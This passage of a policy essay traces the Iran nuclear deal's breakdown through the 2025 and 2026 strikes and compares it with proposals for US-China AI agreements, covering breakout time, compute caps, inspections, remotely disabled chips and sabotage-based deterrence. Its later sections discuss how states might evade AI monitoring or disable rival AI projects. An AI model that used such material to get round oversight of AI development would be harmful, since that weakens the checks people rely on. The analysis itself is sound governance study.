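The later steps were harder to reverse. In December 2020, after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's parliament ordered enrichment to 20% and a cut in inspections. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021. On 23 February, according to the IAEA, it stopped implementing its JCPOA commitments altogether, including the Additional Protocol. In April, days after sabotage damaged the Natanz plant, Iran started enriching to 60%. Reaching that level takes about 99% of the enrichment work needed for weapons-grade uranium.

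In June 2022 Iran removed all the cameras and other monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency lost what it calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record from one inspection to the next, for centrifuges, their rotors and bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It reported that it could never restore that record. Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under the safeguards agreement, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had made.

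The Biden administration opened talks in 2021 to bring the United States and Iran back into the deal. Iran rejected a draft in 2022, according to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*. Iran wanted the IAEA to close its inquiry into the undeclared sites, and it wanted a guarantee that the next U.S. president would not leave the deal as Trump had. Biden could not give that guarantee because the deal was nonbinding and any successor could abandon it.

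The IAEA estimates for mid-June 2025 give the scale of the change.

| Subject | JCPOA limit | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment level | 3.67% | 60% |
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
| Centrifuges installed for enrichment | 5,060 IR-1s | More than 20,000, including IR-2m, IR-4 and IR-6 machines |
| Fordow | No enrichment | Enrichment up to 60% |

Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was almost 49 times the deal's limit. It included 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, which by an IAEA yardstick is enough for ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriches it further, according to Murphy (2026) in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

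### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over the undeclared sites. The German broadcaster DW reported 19 votes in favour, three against and 11 abstentions. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site, and told the agency that day that it would be at Esfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day and the visit never took place.

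The United States joined the campaign on 22 June with attacks on three nuclear sites, and the fighting ended two days later. The IAEA judged from satellite images that the campaign's strikes had extensively damaged both enrichment plants at Natanz, including the underground halls, and expected "very significant damage" at Fordow. The strikes also damaged the conversion plant at Esfahan, destroyed two buildings at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj and hit the unfinished reactor at Arak.

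The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Until the attack, inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plants regularly, including Fordow on 10 June and the pilot plant at Natanz on 11 June. They had verified all but 8 kg of the 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report by its director general. Since the attack, the agency has been unable to confirm how much remains or where it is. Murphy reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg is still at one site.

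The strikes set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium but left the most dangerous part of its stockpile unaccounted for, and a few hundred kilograms of uranium is much easier to hide than a hall of centrifuges.

### Snapback

After the strikes, the E3 could still use the 2015 deal to restore UN sanctions on Iran. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could have blocked any new sanctions. The negotiators had avoided this problem by requiring a vote to keep the old sanctions lifted, so a single veto would bring them back.

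The deal first allowed 35 days for talks about a complaint, in the Joint Commission and then among foreign ministers or an advisory panel. If the talks failed, a state in the deal could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance". Under Resolution 2231, the Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it adopted none, its six earlier resolutions against Iran came back into force automatically. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop this, because stopping it required a new resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could veto.

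On 20 August 2020, the Trump administration's secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, tried to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The administration argued that Resolution 2231 still listed the United States as a participant in the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members objected, including Britain, France and Germany, saying the United States had given up the right to restore sanctions when it left the deal. The Council took no action. The United States declared the sanctions restored a month later, but other major powers ignored the declaration, and the Biden administration withdrew it in February 2021.

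The E3 had never left the deal. They began the procedure on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October. They had offered to wait if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and returned to talks with Washington. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won four of the nine votes it needed. A Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision for six months also won four. The sanctions returned on 28 September.

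Russia and China called the E3's use of snapback invalid. They argued that the E3 had skipped steps in the dispute procedure and had themselves broken the deal in 2023 by keeping sanctions that were due to end. Still, the E3 had a far better claim to use snapback than the United States did in 2020. The IAEA now reports on Iran's compliance with the six restored resolutions. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the E3 and the United States published by the UK government, calls those resolutions' provisions "a clear, legal and operational reality". But the restored sanctions put less pressure on Iran than the ones it faced before 2015, because Russia and China, both permanent members of the Security Council, reject them.

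Snapback did not bring the inspectors back either. On 9 September, during the 30-day snapback period, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections. Iran took no steps to carry them out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the Cairo agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed a resolution calling for information on the uranium.

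### The 2026 war and the June memorandum

Iranian and US negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the IAEA's Rafael Grossi advising on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. A ceasefire followed on 8 April.

This second campaign did far less to the nuclear programme. The IAEA observed damage to the entrance buildings of the main Natanz plant, severe damage to the heavy-water plant near Arak and a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr power reactor. The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran’s Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change* reported in June that the agency's assessment of the programme had barely changed after three months of war. The agency still could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile, the number of centrifuges or whether Iran had stopped enriching.

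On 18 June the two governments signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war. Iran promised to maintain the "current status quo" of its nuclear programme, and both sides agreed to negotiate a final settlement within 60 days. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that, a week later, Grossi expected inspections to resume. But Iran did not let inspectors into the bombed sites, and the 17 August deadline passed without an agreement. Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026) attributes the failure to slow progress in the talks amid rising tensions.

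On 9 September the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action because Russia and China can veto it.

The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance in a resolution of 12 June 2025, before the first strikes, and based the finding on the undeclared sites. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the strikes. The board's resolution of 10 June 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), which has the same title as the 2025 one, only recalls the finding and regrets that Iran has not remedied the non-compliance. The date matters because Iran blames the present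 dispute over inspections on the attacks.

By November the IAEA still did not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Esfahan and was "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In the previous quarter the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran told the board that the United States, as a member, would learn whatever inspectors found and might use it to choose targets, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. That fear is reasonable after two bombing campaigns, though the IAEA insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

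Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said on 5 December that the June memorandum could still serve as a basis for talks. Two days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country's leader had not authorised any talks and that there were no IAEA inspectors in Iran, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

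### Withdrawal, flawed terms or Iranian conduct?

The US withdrawal best explains when the deal broke down. Iran kept to the enrichment caps for more than three years, including a full year after Trump's announcement, and openly said its first breaches were a response to the sanctions.

The withdrawal explains only part of what Iran did afterwards. Iran could have answered the sanctions without enriching to 60%, a level for which the E3 saw no credible civilian use, or removing the cameras. It also turned down the 2022 draft. Iran's choices after 2019 made the deal very hard to repair. Iran had also kept undeclared material or equipment at Turquzabad while the United States was still in the deal, so that concealment cannot have been a reaction to the withdrawal.

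One-sided enforcement harmed the deal more than the sunset clauses, which set dates for its limits to expire and were Trump's main complaint about its terms. Any of several governments could restore UN sanctions without fear of a veto if Iran broke the deal, but Iran had no comparable remedy if the United States broke it. Iran could only stop complying itself, which meant expanding the nuclear programme that the deal existed to contain. No enrichment cap had expired when Trump withdrew from the deal, so the sunset clauses contributed only by giving opponents a reason to leave.

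The deal was nonbinding, which made it easier for the United States to leave, but the country might have left a treaty too. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, although the Senate had approved both. A treaty would also have needed 67 votes in the Senate, where 58 members voted against the JCPOA, so Obama had to choose between a nonbinding deal and no deal.

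Acton instead concludes from the record that precise agreements last longer than vague ones, even if they permit more than one side would like. He saw the same weakness in the June 2026 memorandum as in the early European agreements. The memorandum did not define the "status quo", so Iran could have dug out buried uranium and called it an environmental clean-up. The two sides agreed only to "discuss the issue" of enrichment. An unnamed US official told critics that "people shouldn't read too much into the language", because the understandings between the two governments mattered more.

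The memorandum's deadline passed two months after Acton wrote. That fits his argument, but talks held under threat of renewed war might have failed with any wording. His argument is strongest for disputes about compliance. Precise terms let inspectors establish that Iran was keeping to the caps in 2018, but Trump could leave the deal without showing a breach.

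## What do proposals for AI agreements take from the deal?

Of these proposals, an essay on AI breakout time follows the deal most closely. Its author wants a pause on the most advanced AI development that would keep the dangerous outcome a set time away, as the 2015 deal did with Iran. The author hurried to publish the essay on the forum LessWrong before Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026.

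### A breakout time for AI

The essay counts an AI system as dangerous if it can do AI research on its own, with each version building a better one, or if it can help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. A pause would permit only models that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to develop into a dangerous system.

The author measures the distance to dangerous AI in time because AI speeds up AI research. Developers already use current models to build the next ones, so the author expects the last fifth of that distance to take less time than the fifth before it. A harmless model can therefore still leave too little time to catch someone who builds on it.

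Regulators could lengthen breakout time by restricting either models or chips. In the author's rough example, allowing OpenAI's GPT-6 might give the same breakout time as allowing an earlier model, Anthropic's Fable 5.0, but twice as many chips. The author leans toward destroying the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The threshold for permitted models would also change. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge might order developers to delete the best permitted model and return to the previous one.

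The breakout time of two to three years includes a safety margin. The author wants breakout to take at least one year in practice, and admits that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. The margin must be wide because nobody knows how many steps separate the permitted models from dangerous ones, or can measure in advance how much faster each step will be than the last. Suppose there are seven steps and the first takes six months. If each later step takes 20% less time than the one before, breakout takes about 24 months. If each takes half as long as the one before, it takes about 12.

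The estimate of Iran's breakout time was much more reliable, because officials could calculate the enrichment work that remained and inspectors had counted the centrifuges. The negotiators also used breakout time only to choose the caps. Under the essay's plan, the United States and China would have to accept a new forecast whenever methods improved, and each would suspect the other of distorting it. If Acton is right that precise terms last longer than vague ones, relying on changing forecasts is a serious drawback.

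Anyone can download open-weight models, so a pause can't reduce the available AI capabilities below theirs. The author estimates that these models are six to eight months behind the best closed models, and that full automation of AI research is one to two years away. Deleting the closed models would therefore leave a breakout time of roughly 18 to 32 months at the current pace, compared with a target of 24 to 36. It would also slow competitors who train their own models cheaply on the answers of better ones. But much of the added breakout time would have to come from restricting chips.

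### Caps that better algorithms erode

Most of the literature on AI agreements relies much less on the Iran deal. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), takes principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls to these. Scher and colleagues mention the deal only in passing, alongside sabotage and air strikes on Iran, and draw far more on US-Soviet arms control and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Their choice makes sense because the Iran deal capped one country's programme, whereas an AI agreement would have to bind both the United States and China.

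Their draft treaty relies on compute thresholds. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Developers could not give an existing model more than 10²³ operations of further training. These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Governments would also have to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

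The compute cap that Scher and colleagues propose would limit less as technology improves, as would Iran's cap on centrifuges, though they do not make that comparison. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After two years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations could achieve what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. At that rate, better methods would give AI developers a sixfold gain in about 20 months, as much as Iran gained by replacing an IR-1 centrifuge with an IR-6. Small clusters would also become more dangerous. After two years, 16 H100s could achieve in 81 days what would have taken them two years at the start.

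Better algorithms are also harder to contain than better centrifuges. Iran had to build and install each IR-6 centrifuge, and inspectors could count them. A training method is information, so it can spread overnight and make every existing chip more useful.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI unnoticed. The Iran deal was milder and let Iran keep testing four newer types of centrifuge.

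If methods improved anyway, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower a threshold at once, but only for 30 days. After that, either the United States or China could veto the change. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators adjust the threshold when a model reaches a given level of performance with less computation than the previous best. This is less speculative than forecasting breakout time, but it works only after someone has trained the more efficient model.

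Scher and colleagues also use the idea of breakout time. They acknowledge that existing chips might make it too short, and think that dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend it to a decade or more. They would still keep the chips, so that people can continue using today's AI, and rely on inspection and enforcement to make up for the shorter warning. The negotiators of the Iran deal made a similar compromise when they let Iran keep 5,060 working centrifuges.

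### What inspectors cannot settle

Warning time helps only if governments use it well. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the bombing of Iran in June 2025, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage supports an AI inspectorate. But he points out that the IAEA had access and credibility and that hardly anyone doubted its main findings, yet this did not prevent the war.

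The bombing was not a fair test of the 2015 inspections, because the IAEA had lost its cameras and its wider access years earlier. Brundage also thinks it plausible that the deal would have prevented the crisis if it had survived. Even so, the strikes show that accurate reports do not stop a government from going to war over what it fears will happen next.

Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's uranium, but the United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors could probably keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would struggle with the top thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. Brundage adds that the decisive change in an AI system might take months or only minutes. If it took minutes, any warning would have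 to come from the long lead-up to it.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, considers how agreements are enforced after inspectors find a violation. The IAEA cannot punish violators and can only report them to governments and the UN Security Council. Enforcement therefore depends on the great powers, and the Iran deal weakened after one of them, the United States, withdrew in 2018. In 2021 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's privileges for breaking the chemical weapons ban, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that an AI agreement should aim to give safety research more time, perhaps 10 years or perhaps 50, because no one can expect compliance to last forever.

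Inspections also put the inspected country's secrets at risk. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. To check compliance, each side would want data on the other's chips, power use and network traffic. The same data could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites serve its military. As analysis improves, monitors catch more cheating but also learn more secrets. The inspected country then withholds data, which makes the other side less certain and more demanding.

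Daley draws on the nuclear test ban rather than the Iran deal. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Iran's fear in 2026 that inspectors' findings would help the United States choose targets is an extreme case of the same problem, which is that inspectors may learn more than whether a state is complying. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected side check what the other side has collected, but calls it conjecture whether they could work against a state.

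### In place of snapback

Snapback let Britain, France or Germany restore UN sanctions on Iran without facing a veto. It would not work between the United States and China, because the Security Council has no suspended sanctions on either country to restore, and each would have to agree in advance to a procedure its rival could use against it.

Ordinary sanctions would also put less pressure on either power than they put on Iran, because both can retaliate. China answered US tariffs in 2025 by restricting rare earth exports (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trade penalties might still deter small violations. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as stricter inspections or a suspension of market access, but these would come too late once a country had trained and copied a forbidden model.

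The draft treaty is weaker than the Iran deal on disputes. Every member of the Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would have to consent to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site or a finding that a country had broken the treaty. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against it. Iran had no such power under the 2015 deal, even with Russian and Chinese support. Under the draft, the two countries would have to rely on their own intelligence, and could turn to sabotage or military force as a last resort.

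The draft is tougher on withdrawal than the Iran deal was. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The United States faced no comparable requirements when it left the Iran deal. But a great power determined to leave might keep its chips, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

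They list some technical ways to make refusal harder. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. The countries could also build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

The licence is the closest equivalent to snapback, though the draft does not make the comparison. Chips would stop unless governments voted to keep them running, much as sanctions on Iran returned unless the UN Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Either side could use this power, so enforcement would not be one-sided as it was in the Iran deal.

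That power would also be dangerous, because a government could threaten to stop its rival's chips in a dispute over trade or Taiwan. Parties may claim such powers on doubtful grounds, as the United States did with snapback in 2020. The locks would have to withstand tampering by a state's engineers, and Scher and colleagues think that secure chip controls need another two to five years of development. Licences would not control older chips that lack the lock.

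### Sabotage as enforcement

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other without a treaty. If one country came close to an AI system powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They would start with spying and hidden tampering, which the paper compares to Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's centrifuges. They would then move on to open cyberattacks on cooling or power, and bomb data centres only if all that failed. In the paper's view, air strikes would probably be unnecessary. Since every country could expect this response, none would make the attempt. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

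Iran's history shows that states will sabotage a programme they fear, but it offers much less support for the idea that sabotage produces a stable standoff. Stuxnet reportedly destroyed many centrifuges in 2010, but Iran still had about 19,000 installed before the 2015 deal. Iran responded to the 2021 sabotage at Natanz by enriching uranium to a higher purity, and the strikes of June 2025 left its most highly enriched uranium unaccounted for. An attack on a data centre could fail similarly, because a copy of the model might survive elsewhere.

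Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack would give countries leverage to demand inspections. The talks with Iran before 2015 took place under the threat of force, but once the bombing began, Iran kept inspectors away from the damaged sites. A threat can encourage a country to admit inspectors only while it believes that doing so will keep it safe.

The threat to Iran was also one-sided. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the US-Israeli cyberattacks on Iran as a precedent for sabotage, but says stability requires each side to be able to see and disable the other's projects. Iran could not do this to the United States or Israel. Because China could do it to the United States, and both countries have nuclear weapons, the strikes on Iran are poor evidence that either would dare to bomb the other's data centres. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects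 became resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable.

Data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. It suggests that Iran wanted to inflict losses on Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn whether the sites served enemy forces. None of these motives involves stopping a dangerous AI project.

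Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. A large training run would be harder to move, because it needs thousands of chips in constant contact. The attack therefore supports Hendrycks and colleagues' claim about vulnerability, but it complicates their theory. If countries bomb data centres in ordinary wars, a government whose AI project comes under attack may not know whether its rival wants to stop the project or start a wider conflict.

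### The talks of autumn 2026

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but the announcement after their September summit in Washington set no cap on AI development and provided for no inspections. The two countries announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). They planned the next exchange for November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

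The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

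An incident channel could still be useful. If a training run failed suddenly, the two governments could use the channel to discuss whether the cause was an accident or an attack. Scher and colleagues place secure communication channels in the second of six stages towards their treaty. Negotiations on a training cap come in the third stage, and the cap takes effect in the fourth.
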